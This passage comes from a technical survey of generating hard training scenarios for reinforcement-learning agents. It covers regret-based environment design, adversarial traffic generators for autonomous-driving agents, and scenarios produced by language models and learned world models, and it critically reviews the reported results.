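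*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) modifies PAIRED by adding a bonus for varied actions and having one agent imitate the other, and reports results comparable to those of methods based on prioritized level replay. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* argues that learned designers still tend to do worse than replay.

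### Editing scenarios that already cause trouble

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, replaced the learned designer with random edits. Their method, ACCEL, extends level replay as follows:

1. Draw simple scenarios, such as empty rooms, run the agent in them without training it, and store those with high estimated regret.
2. Replay a stored scenario and train the agent on it.
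3. Make a few random changes to that scenario, such as adding a block or moving the goal.
4. Run the agent in the edited version without training it, and store that version if its estimated regret is high enough.

In the maze experiments, the starting generator produced only empty rooms, so every wall in training came from an edit. Editing can therefore introduce hazards that the starting distribution excludes, but only those that the permitted edits can create.

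Editing can also be much faster than sampling. Suppose a hazard requires 20 yes-or-no features to be set correctly. A random draw gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If the program starts with all 20 wrong, changes one random feature at a time and keeps only changes that increase regret, it needs to try about 72 edits on average.

This calculation assumes that each correct feature makes the scenario a little harder for the agent. ACCEL relies on a similar assumption, that scenarios a few edits apart have similar regret. If the robot falls only when all 20 features are present, the partial versions score no higher than ordinary scenarios, so the program is no more likely to keep them.

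On mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than those in training, ACCEL agents succeeded in 53% of episodes. Agents trained with level replay succeeded in 25%, and the other methods failed. Parker-Holder and colleagues also trained a two-legged walker on terrain with five adjustable parameters, and compared ACCEL with level replay and with ALP-GMM, which chooses parameters based on the agent's recent performance. The shares of test episodes solved, averaged over ten runs, were:

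| Terrain | Level replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Extreme combinations | 1% | 2% | 12% |

Training never included stairs, so the 12% success rate there measures how well practice on other obstacles carried over. The rate is well above the other methods' results, but the walker still failed on most attempts. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that the weaker methods in a related experiment with eight parameters produced too much terrain that was useless for learning. Agents on such terrain may have learned only to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling, without trying to walk forward.

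### How the estimates of regret mislead

ACCEL has no antagonist. Like most later methods, it estimates regret from the agent's own value predictions. The two usual formulas are:

- *positive value loss*: (1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ), where the inner sum runs from step t to the end of the episode, δₖ is the prediction error at step k, and λ controls how much later errors count;
- *maximum Monte Carlo*: (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ)), where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever had in that scenario.

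The first measures how much better the episode went than the agent predicted, and the second measures how far the agent's predictions fall short of its best past result. Neither requires knowing what a better agent could do.

To see what can go wrong, suppose that success returns 1 and failure returns 0, and that the agent cannot tell scenarios apart and always predicts 0.6. With no discounting and λ = 1, solvable scenarios get these scores on average:

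| Agent's success rate | True regret | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Positive value loss ranks these scenarios in exactly the wrong order. Maximum Monte Carlo gives the lowest score to the scenario with the highest regret and cannot distinguish among the others.

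Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found a milder version of this problem in a simulated robot that navigates with laser range readings. They collected 2,500 layouts, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. The maximum Monte Carlo score rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was somewhat higher for layouts the robot solved only sometimes, but it was also high for many the robot had already mastered. The researchers suspect the robot sees too little of each layout to predict its return well.

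Regret itself can be a good basis for choosing layouts. Rutherford and colleagues restricted training to solvable layouts and scored each by the robot's failure rate, which is close to true regret in this task. The results were about as good as those of the best practical method they tested. The same score worked poorly when they included impossible layouts, because the program then selected those.

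### Choosing scenarios the agent solves only sometimes

*Sampling for Learnability* scores each scenario by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. By default, it tests the agent on 5,000 random scenarios, stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and replaces them after 50 training updates. Half of the training scenarios come from this store, and the rest are new random scenarios.

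Rutherford and colleagues also tested robustness more strictly than earlier work had. They ran each agent ten times in each of 10,000 random solvable scenarios, identified the α% where it did worst, and reran it in those to get an unbiased success rate. On the navigation task, all methods had similar average success, but agents trained for learnability did better in their worst scenarios. These agents also did better in their worst scenarios on standard mazes and a third set of tasks. A one-in-a-million hazard would have only about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 test scenarios, so these results concern moderately rare difficulties.

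A hazard that the agent always fails has a learnability of zero, the same as an impossible one. A survivable hazard can also score zero if p is estimated from too few episodes. If the robot survives a certain gust 5% of the time, ten trial episodes have a 60% chance of containing no success. Scenarios that the agent now rarely fails also score low. One that it survives 99.9% of the time has a learnability of about 0.001, even if the remaining failures are catastrophic.

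Skipping scenarios with no successes makes sense when the agent earns a reward only for reaching the goal, because repeated failure then gives it no information about what to do differently. Practice on easier scenarios may eventually raise its success rate on the harder ones above zero, and the program can then select them. For example, a robot could progress from moderate gusts to strong ones. But if a hazard has no milder version, its score may stay at zero throughout training.

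Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks that end in either success or failure. For other tasks, they suggest using the variance of returns.

### When regret cannot be reduced

Even when regret is measured exactly, training can stay focused on scenarios from which the agent can learn nothing more. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent earns 1 for choosing correctly and loses 1 for choosing wrongly, so guessing earns 0 on average. An agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the regret stays at 1 however long the agent trains.

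Ordinary mazes in this example give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal, so their regret cannot exceed 0.9. A regret-maximizing designer therefore ends up presenting only the two T-shaped mazes, each half of the time, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. The same could happen to a walking robot if it had to choose its stance before a gust from an unpredictable side. The designer might keep producing such gusts instead of patches of ice that the robot could learn to cross.

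Beukman and colleagues address the problem by repeating the regret game on a shrinking set of scenarios. After the first game reaches equilibrium, the program freezes the agent's behavior in every situation that can arise in the scenarios the designer chose. It then removes those scenarios and starts a new game on the rest. The researchers proved that this preserves the original worst-case guarantee and that no round increases the worst-case regret over the remaining scenarios. However, if a remaining scenario at first looks like a removed one, the frozen behavior applies there too and may prevent the agent from responding in the best way.

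Agents trained with the ReMiDi algorithm kept improving in tests where ordinary regret-based training stalled. The full procedure would continue until the designers had covered every scenario, which Beukman and colleagues, who developed it, acknowledge is infeasible in practice.

### TRACED and dynamic generation

Recent work has focused on improving the scores used to select scenarios and the designers that generate them. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps ACCEL's editing loop and adds two terms to the score. The first is the average error of a network that learns to predict what will happen next in the simulator. Adding this error to positive value loss gives the agent more practice on scenarios with unfamiliar dynamics. The second, *co-learnability*, measures how much the estimated difficulty of replayed scenarios falls after the agent trains on a given one. The measure is rough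 because every scenario used in the same round gets the same credit.

On 12 unfamiliar mazes, agents trained with TRACED for 10,000 updates had a higher average success rate than agents trained with other methods for 20,000. When TRACED and ACCEL were both run for 10,000 updates, TRACED's average was 22% higher in relative terms, and it used about 6% more computing time. Cho and colleagues report TRACED's results at 10,000 updates because performance fluctuated later in long runs of both methods. Average success rates do not show whether TRACED reduces rare failures.

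*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, from January 2026, again uses a learned designer, which builds each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it. The program can then reward each of the designer's decisions according to what the agent does next, instead of giving one score for the whole maze.

Its score, *maximised negative advantage*, rises when an episode goes worse than the agent predicted. Suppose the agent predicts a return of 0.5 at the start and 0.8 after the first step, then fails and gets 0. Positive value loss is zero under the earlier assumptions, because the episode went worse than predicted at both steps. The new score is the highest value the agent seemed able to reach, 0.8, minus the actual return of 0, which gives 0.8 at the first step.

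An agent's predictions can be too optimistic in an impossible maze, so the program sets the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. Like learnability, this rule also excludes hazards that the agent could survive but never has. PAIRED can still select such a hazard if its antagonist has survived it.

The main experiments used mazes where a locked door might block the route, in which case the agent had to find a key first. Random generation seldom produces mazes that require the key. On test mazes that required it, level replay with either of the older regret estimates performed very poorly, and sampling for learnability also did poorly. Replay did much better with the new score, and the dynamic designer did best. Its advantage grew when the training mazes were enlarged from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, where useful random mazes are harder to find.

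Training with the dynamic designer took about four times as long as training with replay or ACCEL. The program must also be able to determine which parameters affect the agent's next observation. This is simple for the squares of a maze, but a robot's mass affects its motion from the first step, so the designer would have to choose it before then.

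## Hazardous traffic for driving agents

The hazard on a road is often another driver, so generators for driving agents usually keep the road layout fixed and change how one of the other vehicles moves. Driving has become the most developed application of hazard generation because crashes are rare in ordinary traffic, companies have recorded a great deal of that traffic, and simulators can replay the recordings around a car that is learning to drive. Much recent work uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second urban scenes, and MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator that can import them.

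### The curse of rarity

*Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that dangerous events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most driving data contain almost no information about safety. Suppose a car makes ten decisions per second and crashes once in 10,000 hours, or once every 360 million decisions. If only the decisions in the last five seconds could have prevented the crash, they make up about one in seven million.

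Crashes to learn from become rarer as the car improves. A car that crashes a tenth as often needs ten times as much driving to produce the same number.

### Turning a recorded scene into a threat

An early closed-loop system for driving was CAT, short for closed-loop adversarial training, which Zhang, Peng and colleagues introduced in 2023. Later systems mostly keep its basic procedure:

1. Load a recorded scene and choose one vehicle that interacts with the trained car.
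2. Give the first second of the scene to a network that forecasts traffic, and have it propose possible paths for that vehicle, typically 32.
3. Score each path by how plausible it is and how likely it is to cause a collision.
4. Replace the vehicle's recorded path with the highest-scoring one, let the car drive through the scene, and update its policy.
5. Repeat with other scenes and the updated car.

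Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, write the score as a product of three probabilities:

P(path | scene) · P(car's response | path, scene) · P(collision | path, response).

The program scores each maneuver by multiplying the probability that the other vehicle makes it by the probability that it leads to a collision, so a very unlikely maneuver scores low even if it is dangerous. Suppose the other vehicle keeps its lane with probability 0.9, cuts in closely with probability 0.05, and swerves head-on into the car with probability 0.0001. If the collision probabilities, given the car's likely responses, are 0.001, 0.3 and 0.95, the scores are 0.0009, 0.015 and 0.000095, and the program chooses the cut-in because it scores highest.

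The other vehicle then follows its path whatever the car does. It cannot react during the episode, as the adversaries in zero-sum training can.

### Testing a driver and training one

To test automated cars, Feng and colleagues (2023) developed *dense reinforcement learning*, which trains simulated vehicles to attack the car at the right moments. The method removes uncritical steps from the training data and joins the critical ones together, so the vehicles learn from data dense in dangerous situations. Importance weights convert the results into an estimate of the crash rate in normal traffic. The researchers tested a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

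A test like this needs the weights because it has to produce an accurate crash rate. Training systems like CAT leave them out, so their crash rates are not estimates of real risk.

Unavoidable crashes also affect testing and training differently. A nearly impossible attack gets a tiny weight in a test and hardly affects the estimate, but in training it leads to the car being penalized for a crash that no action could have prevented. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, note that stress tests may need extreme scenarios, while training needs ones that are difficult but realistic.

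### Adjusting aggression and realism

Nie and colleagues' generator, SAGE, lets engineers choose between danger and realism without retraining it. It uses preference learning, a technique from the training of language models. The program samples several paths for a vehicle, forms pairs, and labels one path in each pair as preferred. It then minimizes

−log σ( β · [ log G(Y₊)/G₀(Y₊) − log G(Y₋)/G₀(Y₋) ] ),

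where Y₊ is the preferred path and Y₋ the other, G is the generator's probability for a path, G₀ is the probability before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to between zero and one, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred path becomes more likely and the other less likely, relative to the original generator.

In SAGE, a path that complies with the road map always beats one that does not. Between two valid paths, the preferred one has the better weighted score for danger and realism. Nie and colleagues train two copies of the generator, one with most of the weight on danger and the other with most of it on realism. They then average the parameters of the two networks:

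θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_realistic + λ · θ_dangerous.

Changing λ from 0 to 1 gradually turns ordinary lane-keeping into aggressive cut-ins or sudden braking.

They measured how often each generator caused a collision, first with a car that simply followed its recorded path and then with a trained driver. The penalties come from the first test, and lower values are better:

| Generator | Collisions, recorded path | Collisions, trained driver | Unnatural behavior | Crossing lines |
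|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 100% | 66% | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| CAT | 95% | 30% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| SAGE, most realistic | 16% | 11% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| SAGE, balanced | 50% | 14% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SAGE, most dangerous | 76% | 28% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

CAT caused many more collisions than SAGE when the car could not react, but only slightly more against a trained driver. Much of CAT's extra danger therefore came from attacks that a trained driver could avoid. CAT's paths were also much less realistic than SAGE's.

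Nie and colleagues trained a driver by gradually making SAGE's attacks more aggressive and more frequent. In SAGE's most dangerous scenes, this driver crashed in 31% of episodes, compared with 37% after training with CAT, 33% with fixed rules and 44% with recorded traffic alone. But the drivers trained with CAT and with fixed rules likewise had the lowest crash rates on the kind of attack they had trained on, at 30% in CAT's test scenes (compared with 31% for the SAGE-trained driver) and 29% in rule-based scenes (compared with 33%).

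A realism filter based on ordinary traffic may rate the behavior that leads to real crashes as implausible, because ordinary recordings contain very few crashes. To address this, Stoler and colleagues (2025) developed real-world crash grounding (RCG). They first trained a network to represent driving behavior using ordinary recordings, then refined it on a small set of real crashes reconstructed from video. They used this representation instead of handwritten scores to select dangerous paths in two existing generators. Driving agents trained on the resulting scenes had success rates 9.2% higher on average across seven test settings. This figure does not show how much of the gain came from avoiding crashes, since an agent can also fail by leaving the road or not finishing the route.

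### A shared objective for attacker and driver

CAT looks for collisions, but the car's reward usually also depends on staying on the road and making progress. An attacker that considers only collisions can miss other failures. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, in which the attacker tries to lower the driver's whole return. The ideal attacker would choose path Y in scene X with probability

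P(Y | X) = P₀(Y | X) · exp(−J(Y)/τ) / Z,

where P₀ is the path's probability in ordinary traffic, J(Y) is the driver's return against it, τ is a temperature, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

Like the imaginary opponent in CVaR, this attacker can only rescale existing probabilities, so it never chooses a path that has zero probability under the traffic model.

As in QARL, a lower temperature makes the attacker more harmful. If two equally plausible paths would leave the driver with returns of 40 and 41, the attacker picks the more harmful one 55% of the time at τ = 5 and almost always at τ = 0.1. A temperature of 0.1 worked best in the experiments. Always choosing the worst path overwhelmed the driver early in training, and a temperature of 5 gave results close to those of domain randomization.

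Simulating the car against all 32 candidate paths would take too long. ADV-0 instead compares each path with the car's five most recent paths through the same scene and calculates geometrically how much progress the car would make and whether it would crash. When the researchers checked this shortcut against 12,800 full simulations, it correctly ranked 80% of the pairs whose returns differed by more than five points. Attacks selected for low return caused slightly fewer crashes than those selected for collisions alone (51% against 57%), but caused other failures much more often (21% against 8%).

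As the driver improves, its remaining failures involve paths that the original generator rarely proposes. ADV-0 therefore keeps updating the generator during training by preference learning, preferring the path that gives the current driver the lower return. In a comparison using one learning algorithm, drivers trained this way crashed in 25.5% of tests. When the researchers chose the preferences once, based on the initial driver, and then left the generator fixed, the crash rate was 37.8%, which was worse than the 34.4% from training on recorded traffic alone.

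The main experiment used 400 Waymo scenes for training and another 100 for testing. The crash rates below are averages over six learning algorithms, each run five times:

| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
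| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| ADV-0, fixed generator | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

The drivers trained with CAT and with rule-based attacks did not do best against their own kind of attack, unlike in Nie and colleagues' experiment. ADV-0 had the lowest average crash rate in every column. About half of its advantage over CAT was present with the fixed generator, and the rest came from updating it. But the results varied between learning algorithms. With TD3, a common algorithm for continuous control, the ADV-0 driver crashed more often in recorded traffic than the CAT driver (18.7% against 16.0%).

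*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also gives a lower bound on the driver's return in real traffic. It is the return under attack minus

(√2 · γ · V_max / (1 − γ)) · √D,

where V_max is the largest possible value of a state, γ is the discount, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacker's paths and the original traffic model's. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 140 times V_max. The subtracted term therefore exceeds the largest possible value once D is above about 0.00005, and the bound then guarantees almost nothing. The proof also assumes that the original traffic model closely matches real traffic.

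### Attacks that a driver can escape

A car trained on too many unavoidable crashes can learn not to drive. Zhang, Xu and Li (2024), for example, used a language model to propose scenarios in ChatScene and reported that with prolonged training their car's behavior drifted toward stopping.

An agent that meets too many unavoidable crashes in training can learn not to drive. Suppose a car gets 20 points for finishing a route, loses 10 for crashing, and gets none for staying put, where it is never hit. Driving is better than staying put only if fewer than two-thirds of scenes end in an unavoidable crash. If engineers raise the penalty to 100 to make the car safer, staying put becomes better once more than one scene in six ends that way.

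A milder version of the same problem seems to appear in Nie and colleagues' results. In SAGE's scenes, their CAT-trained driver was 22% slower than the driver trained on recorded traffic, and the rule-trained driver 32% slower. Both crashed less often than the driver trained on recorded traffic but completed less of the route. The SAGE-trained driver was slightly faster than the one trained on recorded traffic and completed more of the route.

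Mei and colleagues' system, AlignADV, is designed to remove attacks that the car cannot escape. A hand-coded expert driver, which is given every other vehicle's future positions, attempts each generated scene. The scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. Preference learning then trains the generator to favor solvable paths over unsolvable ones.

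Before this training, 606 generated paths were unsolvable, and afterward 20 were. The reported percentages imply about 15,360 paths in total, so only 4% were unsolvable before training. But a generator that picks the most threatening of 32 candidates may choose unsolvable paths much more than 4% of the time. The remaining attacks were about as dangerous as before, with the shortest time to collision averaging 0.58 seconds both before and after training.

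The expert is an imperfect test of whether a hazard can be avoided. It brakes for threats from the front or side, accelerates away from threats behind if the road ahead is clear, and otherwise follows its lane. It cannot swerve, so a hazard that a driver could avoid only by swerving counts as unsolvable, and the generator learns to produce fewer of those. The expert also uses information about the future, so it may escape some hazards that no real driver could anticipate.

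AlignADV also predicts which scenes the current driver will fail. It records the driver's actions in 149 standard situations, called a "behavioral fingerprint", and combines them with the driver's intended actions and value estimates in states from earlier runs of the scene. A network uses this data to estimate the probability that the driver will succeed. Its predictions were right 73% of the time. Of the 10% of cases it rated most likely to fail, 88.5% were failures.

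The program then samples scenes in proportion to 1 − p. Mei and colleagues describe the method as guided by learnability, but the earlier learnability score was p(1 − p). That score is zero for a scene the driver always fails, while the new rule gives such a scene the highest weight. This could help with a survivable hazard that the driver has never survived, provided the expert judges solvability correctly.

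Mei and colleagues used 382 Waymo scenes for training and 98 for testing, with TD3 as the learning algorithm. The final crash rates were:

| Training | Recorded traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| Solvable attacks, random sampling | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Solvable attacks, sampled by past results | 14.9% | 35.0% |
| Solvable attacks, sampled by predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% |

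The full method also completed the largest share of the route in both kinds of traffic, so its lower crash rate did not come from stopping. The benefit of solvability alone is less certain. In recorded traffic, solvable attacks with random sampling lowered the crash rate by 1.2 points relative to CAT, or about one test scene, and results varied by more than that between runs.

Mei and colleagues also report that AlignADV needed 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in recorded traffic below 16%. CAT crossed that threshold only after about 950,000 of its million steps and ended training at 15.95%. AlignADV's advantage might have been smaller at a higher threshold.

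### What the crash rates measure

Training with SAGE, ADV-0 or AlignADV lowered crash rates in generated traffic, which for SAGE and ADV-0 included attacks from other generators as well as their own. ADV-0 and AlignADV also lowered crash rates in held-out recorded traffic, and Nie and colleagues report that SAGE's driver had the best overall performance in recorded scenes. All of these tests took place in simulation. Feng and colleagues used a real car on test tracks, but to evaluate it rather than train it. None of these results shows that training on generated traffic made a car safer on real roads.

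The three sets of results are also not fully independent. Wei Ma and Jian Sun coauthored all three papers, which use the same simulator, recordings from the same dataset, and CAT as a baseline. Agreement among the papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated groups would be.

Another limitation is that the drivers still crashed often. Even AlignADV's best driver crashed in about one in every eight or nine recorded scenes, each only nine seconds long. ADV-0's researchers selected their scenes for complex interactions, which makes such rates less surprising, but the drivers still had many failures to learn from. The experiments do not show how much generated attacks would help a car that crashes once in 10,000 hours, and a test set of 100 scenes is far too small to measure such a rate.

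ADV-0 includes one test aimed at rarer events. It uses scenes with very short times to collision, hard braking or unusual paths, selected from another 500 held-out Waymo scenes. When the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, the ADV-0 driver had near misses in 61% of episodes, compared with 75% for the CAT driver and 85% for the driver trained on recorded traffic. But a near miss counted only if no collision followed, so a driver could lower its near-miss rate by crashing. The listed shares also imply only roughly 16 to 37 scenes in each category.

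The same paper used ADV-0 to retrain two existing planners, which choose a whole path for a controller to follow. One of them, PlanTF, crashed in 42.0% of scenes with ADV-0 attacks before retraining and 29.3% afterward. In ordinary recorded traffic, its crash rate fell only from 22.0% to 19.9%.

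## Scenarios written by language models and learned world models

CAT and its successors choose among paths that a traffic model proposes for a vehicle already in the recording, so they cannot add a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. A large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text, can describe such an event without anyone first listing it as a parameter, because people have written about many like it. A language model can therefore bring hazards into training that CAT and its successors exclude, but only if the simulator can run them.

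### ScenGE: from a harmless scene to a coordinated threat

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, present ScenGE, which starts from a short description of an ordinary scene, such as a car driving across a junction. It adds danger in five steps:

1. Search a small library for entries relevant to the scene. The library holds 27 traffic regulations from three countries, 100 driving-test questions with answers, and 14 types of situation that precede crashes.
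2. Give these entries and the scene to a language model, which invents one threatening road user and specifies its type, position and behavior, along with the type of road and the state of the traffic light.
3. Put these values into a template in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, and run the result in CARLA, a driving simulator.
4. Add ten background vehicles, record their normal paths, and find the four whose movements relate most closely to those of the tested car and the threat.
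5. Alter those four paths so that the vehicles crowd the tested car or block its view of the threat, with a penalty for jerky motion.

In one scenario, a pedestrian emerges from a hidden position while one vehicle blocks the line of sight and another occupies the lane the car might have swerved into. Altering six paths caused collisions in 78.1% of scenarios, lower than the 82.0% for altering four. Liu and colleagues suspect that six vehicles behaving oddly made the tested car more cautious.

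The ScenGE experiments ran 800 scenarios from each generator against three driving agents trained by reinforcement learning. ScenGE's collision rate was 82.0%, which was 31.96 percentage points above the average of five other generators. The paper's abstract reports this difference as 31.96% more "severe collision cases", but the figure counts collisions and does not measure how hard the cars hit. ChatScene, the most similar method, also uses a language model and reached 75.1%, about seven points below ScenGE.

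Liu and colleagues also tested whether the scenarios were useful for training. They trained one driving agent on scenes from eight routes in each of eight traffic situations, then tested it on the two remaining routes in each situation. Its crash rate was 3.1% after training with ScenGE, 4.3% with ChatScene, and between 13.5% and 21.6% with the other four generators. The paper's text describes the 3.1% as a reduction, but its table lists it as the crash rate after training. If the test used ten scenes per route, as the main experiment did, it contained 160 scenes, and the difference between ScenGE and ChatScene is about two crashes.

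The evidence from outside the simulator is limited. On 140 real recorded scenes with some hidden risk, the agent's path was 21.7% closer to the recorded one after training than before, but this does not measure crashes avoided. Liu and colleagues also staged two of the hazards on a closed road, 15 times each. A real automated vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian in 11 runs and failed to avoid a scooter in nine. These two hazards are therefore physically possible, but the test did not measure whether training on them helps.

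### VILTA: a vision-language model in the training loop

ScenGE's language model writes the threat before the episode begins. *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to change traffic while the driving agent trains.

A fixed rule selects the vehicle nearest to the trained car within a danger zone and assigns it a maneuver based on its position. A vehicle ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, one in the lane to the right cuts in, and an oncoming one crosses into the car's lane or makes a U-turn. The program calculates an ordinary path for the vehicle, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash edits that path to carry out the maneuver. The program then smooths the edited path and passes it through a controller that keeps the motion physically feasible.

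The rule thus specifies that a vehicle will cut in, and the model determines how. An event missing from the rule table cannot occur, which removes much of the appeal of using a language model as a generator. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the predefined rules are a limitation.

Starting from an ordinary path mattered. Paths the model wrote from scratch were about as varied as the edited ones, but they came no closer to the trained car than ordinary traffic did.

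Chen and colleagues trained agents in one simulated town and tested them there and in two others. They compared VILTA with CAT and with VLM-RL, which uses a vision-language model to calculate rewards instead of to create hazards. The average crash rates over the three towns were:

| Training | Traffic with VILTA's maneuvers | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 48% | 25% |
| CAT | 57% | 29% |
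| VILTA | 34% | 21% |

The first column favors VILTA because VILTA's own editor controlled the hazardous vehicles. In ordinary traffic, the CAT agent had fewer collisions per kilometer (1.6 against 4.8), though most of the difference came from one town. Each figure also comes from only three training runs, and the published averages and spreads are consistent with only ten test drives per run in each town.

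The proportion of edited scenes may have mattered more than any part of the editing process. The main comparison used one edited scene for every two ordinary ones. With one for every four, the crash rate in hazardous traffic in the training town fell from 50% to 27%, and it was 30% with one for every eight or sixteen. Crash rates in ordinary traffic were also lower with fewer edited scenes.

### Generators that write code

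A language model has more freedom if it writes the scenario's program. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a language model writes programs for Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures on deeper and deeper floors. Each program sets the starting map, the agent's equipment and the goal. It can also change rules, such as how much damage creatures do or how quickly the agent gets hungry.

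To derive a new scenario, the system picks a stored one that the agent solves at least half the time, provided the agent still fails more than three-quarters of the time in every variant already derived from it. The language model receives a description of that scenario and the agent's success rates, describes a suitable next scenario, and then turns the description into Python code.

The system tests each program by running the agent briefly in the new scenario, and discards any that fail to compile or stop with an error. About 60% pass. The system requests 12 programs for every 10 it needs and fills the remaining places with stored scenarios.

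This check finds broken code but not unsolvable scenarios, since a program that walls the agent in could still run without errors. Scoring by learnability provides a second filter, because replay will seldom select a scenario that the agent never solves. However, the agent has already done some training on the scenario by the time this filter applies.

After two billion steps, agents trained this way had an average return of 48.55, 17% higher than the 41.59 achieved by the best alternative. The improvement was greatest for events that agents seldom reached. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while agents trained by other methods never did. Gnome warriors live on a floor that agents trained by the best alternative reached in only 9% of episodes, so ordinary training offered little practice against them. A generated scenario can start the agent near them with suitable equipment.

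When the language model wrote code without receiving the earlier scenario or the agent's results, the average return was 41.12, about the same as with ordinary training. When it could choose only the goal and not change the world or its rules, the return was 42.82. The reported gain from the full method is for equal numbers of steps, but the full method took about 32 hours, compared with nine for ordinary training on the same hardware, partly because every new program had to be compiled.

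The experiment measured skill at a game rather than protection against hazards, but the method could be adapted. For the walking robot, a language model could write a staircase with a missing step or a door that swings into the robot's path. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* acknowledges that a fixed engine keeps the physics valid but rules out new mechanics. The language model therefore could not add soft mud to a simulator with rigid ground.

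### Learned world models as simulators

A *world model* replaces the simulator's engine with a neural network that has learned from recordings how scenes change. The network generates the next camera image from the current one and the car's next action, and repeating this step produces a simulated drive. Engineers do not have to program each object, so a world model can show hazards for which a conventional simulator has no code.

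Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, built such a simulator on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model (Waymo, 2026). Genie 3 learned from a large, varied set of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo adapted it to generate both camera images and data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Engineers can change a scene by altering the car's actions, the road layout or the other road users, or by writing a request. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, an elephant, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

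These simulations are demonstrations. Waymo says they prepare its driving system for rare situations, and a Google DeepMind post reproduced by Gizmodo says they are for training autonomous vehicles. The announcement does not compare crash rates with and without such training. A realistic video of a flooded street also does not show that the simulated car loses grip at the right water depth.

*PerlAD* (2026) reports that a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning in a learned simulation outperformed existing agents trained by imitation, in tests where the agent's actions affected what happened next. Its world model does not explicitly represent extreme adversarial behavior, so the result is stronger evidence for training in a learned simulator than for generating hazards there.

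### Crashes that disappear

A world model can reproduce the shortage of hazards in its training data. In most driving datasets, even dangerous moments nearly always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested the effect on two existing models, Vista and GEM, using 100 recorded accidents. For each accident, the models received an image from shortly before the crash, along with the path the recording car followed, and had to generate the rest.

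Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In the other cases, the models often slowed the car despite the path they were given, or kept the gap to the other vehicle constant. In one case, Vista made a crossing van disappear.

An agent trained in such a simulator could learn to take risks. Suppose an overtaking maneuver gains 2 points but causes a crash 10% of the time, and a crash loses 100 points. Overtaking then scores −8 points on average. If the world model reproduces only 9% of those crashes, overtaking appears to score +1.1 points on average, and training will encourage it.

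The researchers trained a new model on a roughly equal mix of routine driving and real accident videos, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. The model generated a collision in 86% of the accident cases. It also generated false collisions in 8% of routine clips from the accident collection, compared with 2% for the older models. In clips from an ordinary driving dataset, it did so no more than 1% of the time.

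Even a 1% false alarm rate can matter when crashes are rare. If one clip in 1,000 leads to a crash, a model with these rates would generate about 12 false collisions for every real one. An agent trained on its output could learn to brake for dangers that do not exist.

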